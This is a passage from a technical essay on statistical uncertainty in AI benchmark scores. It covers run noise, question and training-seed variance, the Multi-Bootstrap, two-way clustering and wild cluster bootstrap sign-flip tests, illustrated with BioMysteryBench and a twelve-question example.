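With two or more runs per question, multiplying the bootstrap variance by K/(K − 1) corrects the bias, as does drawing K − 1 runs from each question instead of K. Adding questions doesn't help, because every question has the same proportional bias. Wang shows that this bias leaves run noise in estimates of the variance between questions, which inflates them. With five runs per question on MATH500 and no correction, the estimates for paired differences had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

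### Run noise from whole-benchmark scores

A common shortcut is to run the whole benchmark K times and take the standard deviation of the K overall scores. If every answer has its own seed, this estimates the same quantity, because the variance of one overall score is the sum of the question variances divided by n², which equals R/n.

The shortcut of estimating variance from overall scores alone is far less precise than using question-level results. Wang shows this with a simulation of 100 questions, five runs each and a 50% chance of success on every attempt. The true variance of an overall score is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. Both methods give that value on average, but the estimates from the five overall scores have about 500 times the variance. Their standard deviation is about 70% of the true value, compared with about 3% for the question-level estimates.

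Most of the gain, a factor of 100, comes from having more independent deviations to average. Five overall scores contain only four independent deviations from their mean, whereas 100 questions contain four each, or 400. The other factor of five arises because the success rate is 50%, so every mark lies exactly 0.5 from the true mean and the squared distances hardly vary. If the model had a 90% chance on every question, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 33. An evaluator needs no new data to get this precision, since the question-level marks already exist.

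Estimating the error from the spread of overall scores across runs has the advantage of capturing failures that occur together. If a slow server spoils many answers in the same run, that run's overall score drops and the spread widens, while the question-level formula treats the failures as independent and gives an error bar that is too small. The two methods also give different results when the runs come from separately trained models, because one training seed affects every answer in a run.

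### Predicting the next score

A confidence interval gives a range for the long-run average. Someone who plans to repeat a test may prefer a prediction interval, which gives a range for a future score and is wider because that score will have run noise of its own. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend the formula

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/K + 1/K′).

Here x̄ is the average of K whole-benchmark scores, s is their standard deviation, K′ is the number of future runs to be averaged, and t comes from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. They set K′ equal to K, which gives the range another team should expect for its average if it repeats the experiment.

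They tried this on six models with two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 simple questions and one of 5,760 built from templates. At default settings on the larger set, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo had an interval less than 1 percentage point wide within four repeats. On the smaller set, two models had not reached that width after 30 repeats. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, three repeats were nearly always enough.

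Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. But each run contributes only one whole-benchmark score to s, so s is very unreliable after two or three runs. If two runs happen to score the same, the interval has zero width, and an evaluator who stops there has mistaken chance agreement for stability. Using question-level variances instead would remove most of this risk.

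In the twelve-question example, question-level variances and the normal curve give a prediction interval for A's lead of about 0.13 to 0.37 for a team that repeats all nine runs. For a team that runs each question once, the interval is −0.01 to 0.51, so a single pass over the same twelve bugs could make A's lead look twice as large or make it vanish.

These intervals hold only while the system stays the same. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the smaller set 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0% (p = 0.013). Fixed questions suit this comparison because any set of questions can reveal that two services behave differently. With enough runs to average out the noise, even a difference of 0.7 percentage points can be statistically significant.

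### Two runs-only error bars on BioMysteryBench

Some prominent error bars reflect only variation between runs. BioMysteryBench is a set of bioinformatics problems with objective answers, such as identifying the organ that a sample of cells came from. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) divides it into 76 problems that at least one human expert solved and 23 that none did. Claude models attempted each problem five times, and the chart labels refer to bootstrap sampling "within problems", which indicates that the problems stayed fixed.

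Those bars show how much the score would move if the same model attempted the same problems again. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.5% on the 23 difficult problems. Each answer is marked right or wrong, so the total variance is about 0.18, and the runs-only standard error is at most 4 points. The standard error for a new set of 23 problems could be as high as 9 points, depending on how much of the variance lies between problems.

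Opus 4.6 was less consistent across runs on the difficult problems. Among the problems it solved at least once, it succeeded in at least four of five attempts on 86% of the human-solvable ones and 44% of the difficult ones. Consistent results make a runs-only error bar narrow, but they don't make the choice of problems any less important. The error bar can ignore that choice if the claim is only that Claude solved particular problems that the experts couldn't. It has to account for it if the claim is about Claude's ability in bioinformatics, and Anthropic says it built the benchmark to measure scientific ability.

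Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a public leaderboard updated on November 5, uses the less precise method. Each model's score is the average of three runs of the whole benchmark, and the error bar is the standard error across those three scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.11%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63%. The published percentages and failure counts imply 90 tasks, or 270 attempts per model, so the lead is four attempts.

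With only three scores, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the model's benchmark accuracy about 58% of the time, rather than the 68% given by a normal distribution. A 95% interval would need 4.3 standard errors on each side. Vals AI could get a much steadier estimate of the standard error from the same 270 marks by computing the variance task by task. For the leader, the true runs-only standard error is at most about 2.4 points. The standard error for a new set of 90 tasks is between 2.4 and 4.1 points, so a lead of 1.5 points is weak evidence that Sonnet 5.5 is better at bioinformatics.

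### The dispute over fixed words in psycholinguistics

Psychologists have argued about the same choice. Suppose an experimenter times 30 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. The usual analysis accounted for variation between people but treated the words as fixed. Herbert Clark objected in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that the result then held only for those 40 words, yet researchers generalized to all nouns and verbs. A few unusually easy nouns could produce the effect, and testing more people would make it look more certain.

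Clark's remedy combined two test statistics. F₁ measures the effect against the variation between people, and F₂ against the variation between words. The combined statistic, min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), is always smaller than either, so an effect must be large relative to both kinds of variation to be significant.

Wike and Church replied in 1976 that experimenters pick their words by hand, so the words aren't a random sample even if the analysis treats them as one, and that the stricter test misses real effects. They thought researchers should repeat studies with new words to show that results generalize. In 1999 Raaijmakers and colleagues added that carefully matching or counterbalancing words across conditions can remove the need for a separate allowance for differences between words.

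The reply about hand-picked words also applies to benchmarks. It weakens the case for the question bootstrap but doesn't justify using a runs-only interval for claims about new questions. Giving both models the same questions only partly helps, because A's advantage over B can still vary from question to question, as it does in the twelve-question example.

### Questions from a finite list

The two views are the ends of a scale. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) starts with a researcher who has data on all 50 US states. If the researcher only wants to describe how two groups of states differ, the answer is certain and the standard error should be zero. If the data cover n units drawn at random from a population of M, the sampling variance is multiplied by 1 − n/M, the finite-population correction.

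For a benchmark, the correction applies to the variance between questions but not to run noise:

Var = [ (1 − n/M) Q + R/K ] / n.

With an unlimited population of questions, n/M is zero and the formula is the one for resampling questions. When the benchmark contains the whole population, n/M is 1 and only R/(Kn) remains. This run noise remains because the nine runs of each question are only a sample of its possible runs. Abadie and colleagues similarly allow for uncertainty that remains with complete data, because no one can observe what earnings in a state that raised its minimum wage would have been without the increase.

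If the twelve questions in the example were a random draw from a longer list, and families didn't matter, the standard error would depend on the length of that list:

| Questions on the full list | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.066 |
| 120 | 0.080 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 |

The correction matters when the sample is a sizeable part of a real list, for example when a company tests a model on 200 of its 400 required checks. It makes no practical difference for a benchmark meant to represent all of programming.

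The same issue arises with families of questions. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that correlation within clusters is not by itself a reason to use clustered standard errors. When units are simply observed, the reason to adjust is that the population contains clusters missing from the sample. They simulated a population with 100 clusters and drew 1% of its members at random, so that every cluster was in the sample. The ordinary standard error, 0.004, was correct, while the clustered one was 0.100.

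In the twelve-question example, a team that maintains only those six repositories will see new bugs but no new repositories. Its standard error should therefore include only how much the two paired differences vary within each repository. That gives 0.062, compared with 0.042 for the same twelve bugs and 0.103 for six new repositories.

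## The case for resampling questions and training seeds together

The error bars so far treat the trained models as fixed. A researcher with a new training method usually wants to make the broader claim that the method produces better models. But training is random. A training seed determines the random numbers the network starts with and the order in which it sees the training data. A model trained by the same method with another seed will have somewhat different abilities, and the researcher's claim should hold for that model too.

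Randomness from decoding seeds is nested within each question, so averaging a question's runs accounts for it. A training seed, however, affects the model's answers to every question. If three trained models each answer 500 questions, the data are crossed, and two answers by the same model share the effect of its training seed even when the questions are unrelated. The questions are therefore no longer independent clusters.

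Suppose that model A's nine attempts at each question in the twelve-question example came from nine separately trained copies of A, one attempt per copy. The standard error now depends on which copy solved which question, and the table doesn't show this. The successes on the four questions with mixed results could be spread so that every copy solves exactly 9 of the 12 questions, or concentrated so that three copies solve 11, three solve 9 and three solve 7. The table would be the same in both cases, so the runs-only formula gives 0.028 for both, but the standard error of A's score for these twelve questions would be zero in the first case and 0.048 in the second.

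In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact (one particular trained model) and the procedure that produced it. A company choosing between two released models is comparing artifacts. It will never use the models that other seeds would have produced, so its error bar can leave out variation across training seeds. A claim that one training method beats another is about procedures, so testing it requires several trained models per method.

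### The variance of a score over several training seeds

Let n questions and S training seeds form a grid, with one score for each combination. The score on question i of the model trained with seed s is

yᵢₛ = μ + aᵢ + bₛ + cᵢₛ.

Here μ is the method's expected score over all questions and seeds, aᵢ is how much easier or harder than average question i is, and bₛ is how much better or worse than average the model from seed s is across all questions. The interaction cᵢₛ is whatever belongs only to that combination, for example because one model happened to learn geometry unusually well. It also includes the noise from decoding. If the three parts have variances Q, T and I, the variance of the overall average is

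Var = Q/n + T/S + I/(nS).

The seed term T/S doesn't depend on n, because bₛ is the same for all n questions and averaging over them doesn't reduce it.

Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions with a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, and that a model is trained with three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. If questions and seeds don't interact, the variance of the mean score is 0.16/500 + 0.0004/3, or 0.00045, which gives a standard error of 0.021. The standard error would fall to 0.012 with unlimited questions and the same three seeds, or to 0.018 with 100 seeds and the same 500 questions.

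Seed variance matters more when comparing two methods. If both methods answer the same questions, pairing their scores by question reduces the variance from question sampling. But the models are trained separately, so their seed effects are independent and the seed variances add. With three seeds per method and the same seed standard deviation, seed variation alone gives the difference in scores a standard error of 0.016.

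Averaging over the seeds and then resampling questions gives a variance of Q/n + I/(nS), which leaves out the seed term, T/S. Resampling only the seeds gives T/S + I/(nS), which leaves out the question term, Q/n. An error bar for a claim about how a training method performs on new questions should include both terms.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with different starting numbers and data orders. To analyse such collections they proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which works as follows:

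1. Arrange the marks in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each training seed.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement. Separately, draw S columns with replacement.
3. Keep the marks where the drawn rows and columns cross. If a row came up twice and a column three times, the mark where they meet counts six times.
4. Average these marks, and repeat the procedure, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages gives the error bar.

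The paired form is for a change that researchers can apply to an existing model, such as extra training. Each changed model is paired with one that started from the same seed, and the bootstrap draws the same seeds and questions for both. Any seed effects the two models share then cancel in the comparison. The unpaired form is for methods whose models have nothing in common, such as two different architectures. It draws the same questions for both methods but draws their seeds separately. This treats the seed errors of the two methods as uncorrelated, which is cautious unless the true correlation is negative, and Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect that.

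If the rival is a single published model, its seed variance is unknown, so Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the new method and reporting where the rival's score falls relative to it. If each pretrained model was fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) several times, they average over those runs and don't resample them, following Field and Welsh's advice on nested data.

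Sellam and colleagues prove that as the numbers of questions and seeds grow in a fixed proportion, the distribution of the bootstrap's errors approaches that of the real errors, and both approach a normal curve. The proof assumes that the questions and seeds are drawn independently and that the marks have finite variance, which is always true of right-or-wrong marks. It also requires the score to be an average over questions, although they conjecture that the method works for many other measures.

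Two of these conditions often fail in practice. Questions from the same family aren't independent, so an analyst whose benchmark contains families should draw whole families in the second step. And few laboratories can train models with many seeds. As with runs, resampling S seeds reproduces on average only (S − 1)/S of the variance between seeds, which is 96% with 25 seeds but about 67% with three.

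### Two ways of reducing gender bias

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to BERT-based systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Such a system may link "she" to a nurse more readily than to a doctor. They measured this bias across 60 occupations, as the correlation between how strongly the system associated each occupation with women and the actual share of women in it. Among the 25 original models, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one model could have found anything from weak to strong bias.

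The remedy was to train on sentences with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. One version gave each of the 25 models extra training on such sentences. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001. The other version trained 25 new models on swapped sentences from the beginning. Its average correlation was 0.192, against 0.256 for the first version in this comparison. The p-value for that difference depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

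| What the bootstrap resamples | Difference in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Training seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Training from the beginning looks clearly better when the occupations are held fixed, but the evidence is weak once both sources of noise are included. The p-values are one-sided, meaning each is the share of bootstrap samples in which the difference has the opposite sign. Under a normal approximation, they correspond to standard errors of about 0.057 for both sources, 0.027 for seeds alone and 0.041 for occupations alone. The 60 occupations therefore contributed more noise than the 25 seeds, and adding occupations would have helped more than training more models.

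### Two-way clustering

The Multi-Bootstrap has the same sampling scheme as *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007), which draws rows and columns from any grid of data and keeps the intersections. The scheme counts the interaction three times: it is in the row averages, in the column averages, and in the individual marks that each draw picks out. With many rows and columns, the bootstrap variance is about

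Q/n + T/S + 3I/(nS).

If neither questions nor seeds had any effect of their own, this would be three times the true variance. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) derives the same factor for a closely related bootstrap. The excess is usually much smaller. With an interaction standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard error in the 500-question case rises to 0.023, and the formula gives 0.025. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) also finds that the bias is typically upward, so the intervals tend to be too wide rather than too narrow. In large grids where row or column effects dominate, the interaction has little effect, and *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid as the numbers of rows and columns grow.

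Resampling the marks differently cannot remove the bias altogether. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no scheme that resamples the original values correctly estimates the variance of a crossed average in every case. Menzel explains that the variance from any such scheme is a sum of squares, which can never be negative, and that no estimator of this form is consistent; a correct estimator has to subtract something.

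Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, do this with a formula that became standard in economics after its journal publication in 2011:

V = V(question) + V(seed) − V(question and seed).

The first term is the ordinary clustered variance with the questions as clusters, and the second uses the seeds as clusters. Both terms count each mark paired with itself, so the third term subtracts that pair once. Marks that share a question or a seed can be correlated in any way, as long as marks that share neither are uncorrelated. The formula also requires many questions and many seeds. The subtraction can make the estimated variance negative, mostly when there are very few clusters and either the questions or the seeds have no effect.

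Cameron and colleagues tested two-way clustering on the earnings of 1.36 million women in 50 US states over 21 years. They invented laws at random, so a correct test at the 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time. A test that ignored clusters found one 93% of the time. Clustering by state or by year alone gave more than 17%, and clustering by both gave 8.9%. In simulated grids of 10 by 10 clusters, the two-way test rejected a true hypothesis up to 12.6% of the time, even with critical values from a t distribution. With 10 by 100 clusters, the corresponding rate was 9.2%. Using many questions therefore can't make up for having only a few seeds.

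Menzel's own bootstrap splits the data into question effects, seed effects and a remainder, and treats each separately. It assumes that questions and seeds are independent random draws and that their numbers grow at the same rate. Menzel also shows that the average need not follow a normal curve, even in large samples. This can happen when some seeds make a model better at algebra and equally worse at geometry, other seeds do the reverse, and the two subjects are equally common. No seed is better overall and no question is easier overall, but the marks still depend on one another. Menzel proves that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the average across all such cases.

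*Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference with Multiway Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2020) adapts the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by keeping every observation and multiplying the residuals in each cluster by a shared random weight. In crossed data, the residuals can share a weight by question or by seed, but the method cannot reproduce both kinds of dependence at once. It can still work because it compares t-statistics instead of raw differences. If an artificial data set varies too little, its difference and its two-way standard error are both too small, but their ratio can still have the right distribution.

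MacKinnon and colleagues prove that this holds in large samples for several versions. With the three-term formula, using a separate weight for every mark is valid whether marks cluster by question, by seed, by both or not at all. Weights shared within questions are valid if questions have effects of their own, but can fail if only seeds do. The proofs assume that the numbers of questions and seeds both grow, and that relabelling the questions or the seeds would not change the probabilities. In their simulations, the bootstrap tests tended to be much more reliable than tests based on the t distribution. In 10-by-10 grids, however, the three-term formula gave unusable variance estimates in up to a quarter of the samples.

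### How much training seeds matter

The standard deviation between models trained with different seeds should be compared with the standard error from the choice of questions, since both describe the score of a single model. Authors often compare the seed standard deviation with the width of a 95% interval instead, which is about four standard errors, and this makes seeds look less important than they are.

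In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason in Greek. For weeks they had compared data sets and training recipes using one model for each. They then retrained one configuration with two more seeds, and the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. They kept one effect, a 6.9-point difference between two recipes, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

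Two other 2026 studies found similar but less pronounced results. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) used chrF++ to measure how closely models' output matched reference texts. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) tested how often a model for ancient languages ranked the right passage first. All three studies used three seeds. The question standard errors below are the studies' 95% margins divided by 1.96, which assumes that the Greek study's margin of 3.4 points is a 95% margin.

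| Study | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Romanized Nepali | 0.62–0.97 points | 0.43–0.51 points |
| Ancient languages | 0.029 | about 0.015 |

Training noise is larger in every row. This changed the conclusions in the Nepali study. Resampling test items showed a small advantage on chrF++ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over a 3-billion-parameter one, but intervals based on seeds did not separate any of the models on that measure.

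However, three seeds give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. That interval assumes normally distributed scores, but two of their models nearly tied and the third scored far lower. The third model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its lower score came from not following the format. Treating the 4.4-point estimate as exact, they calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

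Training noise also appears in studies with more seeds or more questions, so small samples do not explain it. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) scored models on 600,000 reviews, enough to make question noise negligible, and still found substantial variation across 50 seeds. Those seeds also changed the training examples. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy on many benchmarks, even with the data order fixed, though the common-sense test HellaSwag was relatively stable.

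Which stage of training the researcher repeats also matters. *GSLM2* (2026) studied a speech model trained in two stages, first an encoder that turns sound into units and then a language model that predicts those units. The encoder's seed caused more variance than the language model's on every reported measure, so retraining only the language model would have missed most of the training noise.

Repeating the pretraining of a large model is rarely affordable, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper indicator of seed noise. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different random initializations and ten with different data orders, and compared the noise on each benchmark with how much the score fluctuated between the final checkpoints of one model. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation accounted for 82% of the variation in initialization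 noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. It therefore indicates which benchmarks are sensitive to training seeds, but the high correlation doesn't guarantee that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equally large.

Results for decoding seeds don't carry over to training seeds. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, had four language models answer a multilingual reading test five times each. The average standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.76 points between repeats and 0.59 to 1.24 points from resampling the questions. They add the two variances. This is right for training seeds, because resampling one model's answers can't show how a model trained with a different seed would have scored, but for decoding seeds it counts the run noise twice, as the two-stage bootstrap does.

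### Whether seed variation should count against a method

Researchers disagree about whether an error bar should include seed variation, and Sälevä and colleagues describe both positions. Ulmer and colleagues argued in 2022 for judging significance by the variation between trained models. That same year, Steven Bethard warned against using seeds to estimate a distribution of scores, arguing that developers should tune the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. The collapsed Greek model is irrelevant on this view, because a sensible developer would notice the failure and train again.

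Bethard's argument suits a developer who needs one good model. But picking the best seed makes comparisons between methods depend on how many seeds each developer tried. If scores follow a normal curve with a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three models is on average 1.7 points above the method's mean, and the best of ten is 3.1 points above it. A method could appear 1.4 points better because its developers trained seven more models. Choosing the seed on separate questions keeps luck on the test questions from inflating the winner's score, but the extra attempts still give an advantage. To compare methods that include a seed search fairly, researchers would have to give both the same number of attempts and repeat the entire search several times.

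Wang objects to using a standard deviation across seeds as the whole error bar, because it leaves out the choice of questions. Wang counts training seeds, like decoding, as a source of prediction noise. That works for a total over fixed questions. But the usual formula for prediction noise divides by the number of questions, and a shift that affects every question doesn't shrink as questions are added.

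## The case for the wild cluster bootstrap

An analyst may have very few units to resample, whichever kind they choose. A coding benchmark may take its tasks from six repositories, and a laboratory may train only three models per method. Economists developed the wild cluster bootstrap for testing hypotheses with few clusters. Like the cluster bootstrap, it supports claims about new questions or new families. The two methods differ in how they estimate the size of the difference that chance alone could produce.

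### Why few clusters cause trouble

Economists often have many observations but few groups. *How Cluster-Robust Inference Is Changing Applied Econometrics* (MacKinnon, 2019) analyses 1,156,597 observations of American men's earnings over 37 years. Allowing for correlation within states and within years gives a 95% confidence interval as wide as one from about 28,000 independent observations. The number of states and years limits the precision, just as the number of question families limits it for a benchmark.

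The clustered standard error allows for such correlation, but its justification requires many clusters. With six clusters, it is estimated from only six totals. The G/(G − 1) correction and the t distribution help, but for an average over clusters of equal size, the t distribution is exact only if the cluster totals are normally distributed with equal variances.

Cameron and Miller, with Jonah Gelbach, looked for a better method for studies with 5 to 30 clusters. They adapted the wild bootstrap, which statisticians had developed for a different problem.

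### From unequal variances to clusters

That problem was regression with heteroscedastic errors, meaning that some observations are noisier than others. A regression predicts an outcome from other variables, and the residuals are the gaps between the actual and predicted outcomes. A simple bootstrap for regression draws residuals at random from the whole data set and adds them to the predictions. This goes wrong when the noise varies a lot, because a large residual from a noisy observation can end up on a much less noisy one.

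In 1986 C. F. Jeff Wu proposed leaving each residual with its own observation and multiplying it by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The artificial error averages zero, and its average square equals the square of the original residual, so noisy observations stay noisy. Regina Liu in 1988 and Enno Mammen in 1993 proved that the method works in large samples. Wolfgang Härdle and Mammen called it "wild" because it involves trying to reconstruct each error's distribution from a single residual. One squared residual is a poor estimate of an observation's error variance, but the inaccuracies average out across many observations.

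Cameron and Miller extended the wild bootstrap to clusters by giving all the residuals in a cluster the same weight. They knew of only one earlier clustered version, a brief application by Brownstone and Valletta in 2001. In their simulations, the new method kept its error rate close to the nominal 5% even with five clusters. It became popular in economics.

### The procedure

For example, in a regression of wages on a state law and workers' characteristics, with states as the clusters, the null hypothesis is that the law has no effect.

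1. Estimate the regression and divide the law's estimated effect by its clustered standard error. This is the observed t-statistic.
2. Impose the null hypothesis by estimating the regression again with the law's effect fixed at zero.
3. Compute the residuals from this restricted regression.
4. Draw one weight for each cluster, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiply all the cluster's residuals by it.
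5. Rebuild the data by adding the weighted residuals to the restricted regression's predictions.
6. Estimate the full regression on these artificial data and compute the law's t-statistic in the same way as before.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Imposing the null matters because a p-value describes what would happen if the null were true. The law has no effect in the artificial data by construction, so any effect the regression estimates there is due to chance.

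Using one weight per cluster preserves the correlation within clusters. Suppose two workers in the same state have residuals of 0.3 and 0.2, whose product is 0.06. If they share a weight, both residuals keep their signs or both change them, so the product stays 0.06. With separate weights, the product would be −0.06 half the time and would average zero, so the artificial data would lose the correlation. Residuals from different states get separate weights because clusters are assumed to be independent.

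Comparing t-statistics rather than raw effects corrects for faults in the standard error. If having few clusters makes the standard error too small in the real data, it is probably too small in the artificial data as well, which inflates both sets of t-statistics similarly. In theory, bootstrapping the t-statistic also makes the error in a two-sided test's rejection rate shrink faster as the number of clusters, G, grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/G^1.5, compared with 1/G for the usual methods, so four times as many clusters would cut it to an eighth rather than a quarter. With these weights, the faster rate requires the estimated effect to have a symmetric distribution.

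The number of artificial samples should let the test reject a true null at exactly the stated significance level. *Fast and Wild* (Roodman, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-sided 5% test with 20 artificial samples. If the null is true, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any of 21 ranks, so the test rejects with probability 1/21 instead of 1/20. With 19 samples, the probability is exactly 1/20. This is why analysts use numbers such as 999 or 9,999.

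### Paired differences and sign flips

For a comparison of two AI models, the outcome is the paired difference dᵢ on question i. The regression has no explanatory variables, only an average:

dᵢ = δ + uᵢ.

Here δ is the true difference between the models and uᵢ is everything else that affects the result on question i, including run noise. Each question is its own cluster if the questions are independent; otherwise each family of questions is a cluster. As in the cluster bootstrap, the method uses the average of each question's runs.

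The null hypothesis is δ = 0. Once the analyst imposes it, there is nothing left to estimate, so the residuals are the paired differences themselves. Multiplying them by the family's weight v_g gives artificial differences v_g dᵢ. If T_g is the total of the paired differences in family g, the artificial total over all n questions is

S* = Σ v_g T_g,

and the artificial average difference is S*/n. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) writes the method for an average in the same form, and proves that it fails if the cluster totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite.

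The procedure compares t-statistics, so it also needs the clustered standard error of each artificial data set. Suppose that there are G families of equal size. Each artificial family total v_g T_g then deviates from the average family total, S*/G, and the sum of the squared deviations is

Σ(v_g T_g − S*/G)² = Σ v_g² T_g² − S*²/G = Σ T_g² − S*²/G.

The last step uses the fact that v_g² = 1 for weights of plus or minus one. Including the G/(G − 1) correction, the squared t-statistic is therefore

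t*² = S*² / { [G/(G − 1)] × [Σ T_g² − S*²/G] }.

The sum Σ T_g² does not depend on the signs. A larger S*² makes the numerator larger and the denominator smaller, so ranking the artificial data sets by |t*| gives the same order as ranking them by |S*|. The analyst can therefore skip the regressions and standard errors, flip the signs of the family totals in every possible way, and count how often the sum is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

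Canay, Santos and Shaikh point out in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters* that the wild cluster bootstrap on the raw estimate is numerically the same as a sign-flip test, a much older method, whenever the null hypothesis fixes every coefficient. The derivation above shows that using the t-statistic instead makes no difference for an average over clusters of equal size. When cluster sizes differ, the raw estimate and the t-statistic can rank the sign patterns differently.

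### When the test is exact

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) gives the condition under which a sign-flip test is exact, meaning that its error rate is correct for any number of clusters. Under the null hypothesis, flipping the sign of any cluster's total must leave the joint distribution of the totals unchanged. This holds if the clusters are independent and each total is distributed symmetrically about zero. The totals do not need to be normal or have equal variances.

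Given the sizes of the totals, symmetry makes all 2^G sign patterns equally likely. The observed pattern is therefore a random draw from the full list, and the probability that it is among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. The probability can be lower because the list is finite and may contain ties.

In an evaluation, symmetry holds if the two models have the same chance of success on every question, answer independently and have the same number of runs. Flipping a family's sign then amounts to swapping the columns for A and B in that family, and the swapped data are as probable as the original. Being equally good on average isn't enough for symmetry, because A could win a few families by a lot and lose many by a little. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that such tests are often approximately valid in large samples even without symmetry, provided they use a suitable statistic such as a t-statistic.

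The exact guarantee no longer holds when the regression includes further coefficients, such as one for the effect of question length on the difference between the models. Canay and colleagues study this case with few clusters, each containing many observations. If the explanatory variables are distributed similarly across clusters and dependence within clusters is limited, the test on the raw estimate keeps its error rate at or below the nominal level. The error rate of the test on the t-statistic can exceed that level by at most 2^(1−G), where G is the number of clusters. With eight clusters, this is 0.008.

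### The twelve questions

In the twelve-question example, the family totals are 1, ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓ and 1. In thirds, they are 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and 3, with a sum of 9. Dividing 9 thirds by 12 questions gives the observed difference of 0.25. Six families have 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, which produce these sums:

| Distance of the sum from zero (thirds) | Sign patterns | Share at least this far from zero |
|---|---|---|
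| 11 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.719 |
| 1 | 18 | 1.000 |

The sum is 11 when all six totals are positive and 9 when exactly one of the three smallest is negative. That makes four patterns, and reversing every sign gives four more with sums of −11 and −9. So 8 of the 64 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is 0.125.

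If the analyst treats the twelve questions as independent clusters instead, there are 4,096 sign patterns. Of these, 128 are at least as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.031. A's lead is therefore significant at the 5% level when the analyst clusters by question, but not by family.

The family-level result depends heavily on how the analyst counts ties. Six of the eight extreme patterns, including the observed one, have sums as far from zero as the observed sum. Counting only sums strictly further away would move the p-value from above 0.05 to 2/64, or 0.031. Webb (2014) warns in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* that with few clusters the data do not determine a single p-value.

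Counting ties is safer, and the guarantee that the error rate is at most 5% depends on it. If three families all favoured A, leaving out ties would give a p-value of zero, because no sign pattern gives a sum further from zero than the observed one. Rounding can cause the same mistake, because a computer that stores thirds as decimals may treat two equal sums as different. Adding whole numbers of correct answers avoids this.

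### The smallest possible p-value

The observed sign pattern always counts as being as extreme as itself, and so does its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 2/2^G:

| Clusters | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |

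With five families or fewer, no result can be significant at the 5% level, even if A solves every question and B solves none. The same limit applies to training seeds. A laboratory that trains two methods from the same three seeds and flips signs by seed cannot get a p-value below 0.25.

With six families, a result can be significant only if the same model leads in all of them, so A's small deficit in family 5 prevents significance in the example. With seven families there are 128 patterns, and the six most extreme make up 4.7% of them. If there are no ties, A can then lose one family and still have a significant lead, as long as that family has one of the two smallest totals.

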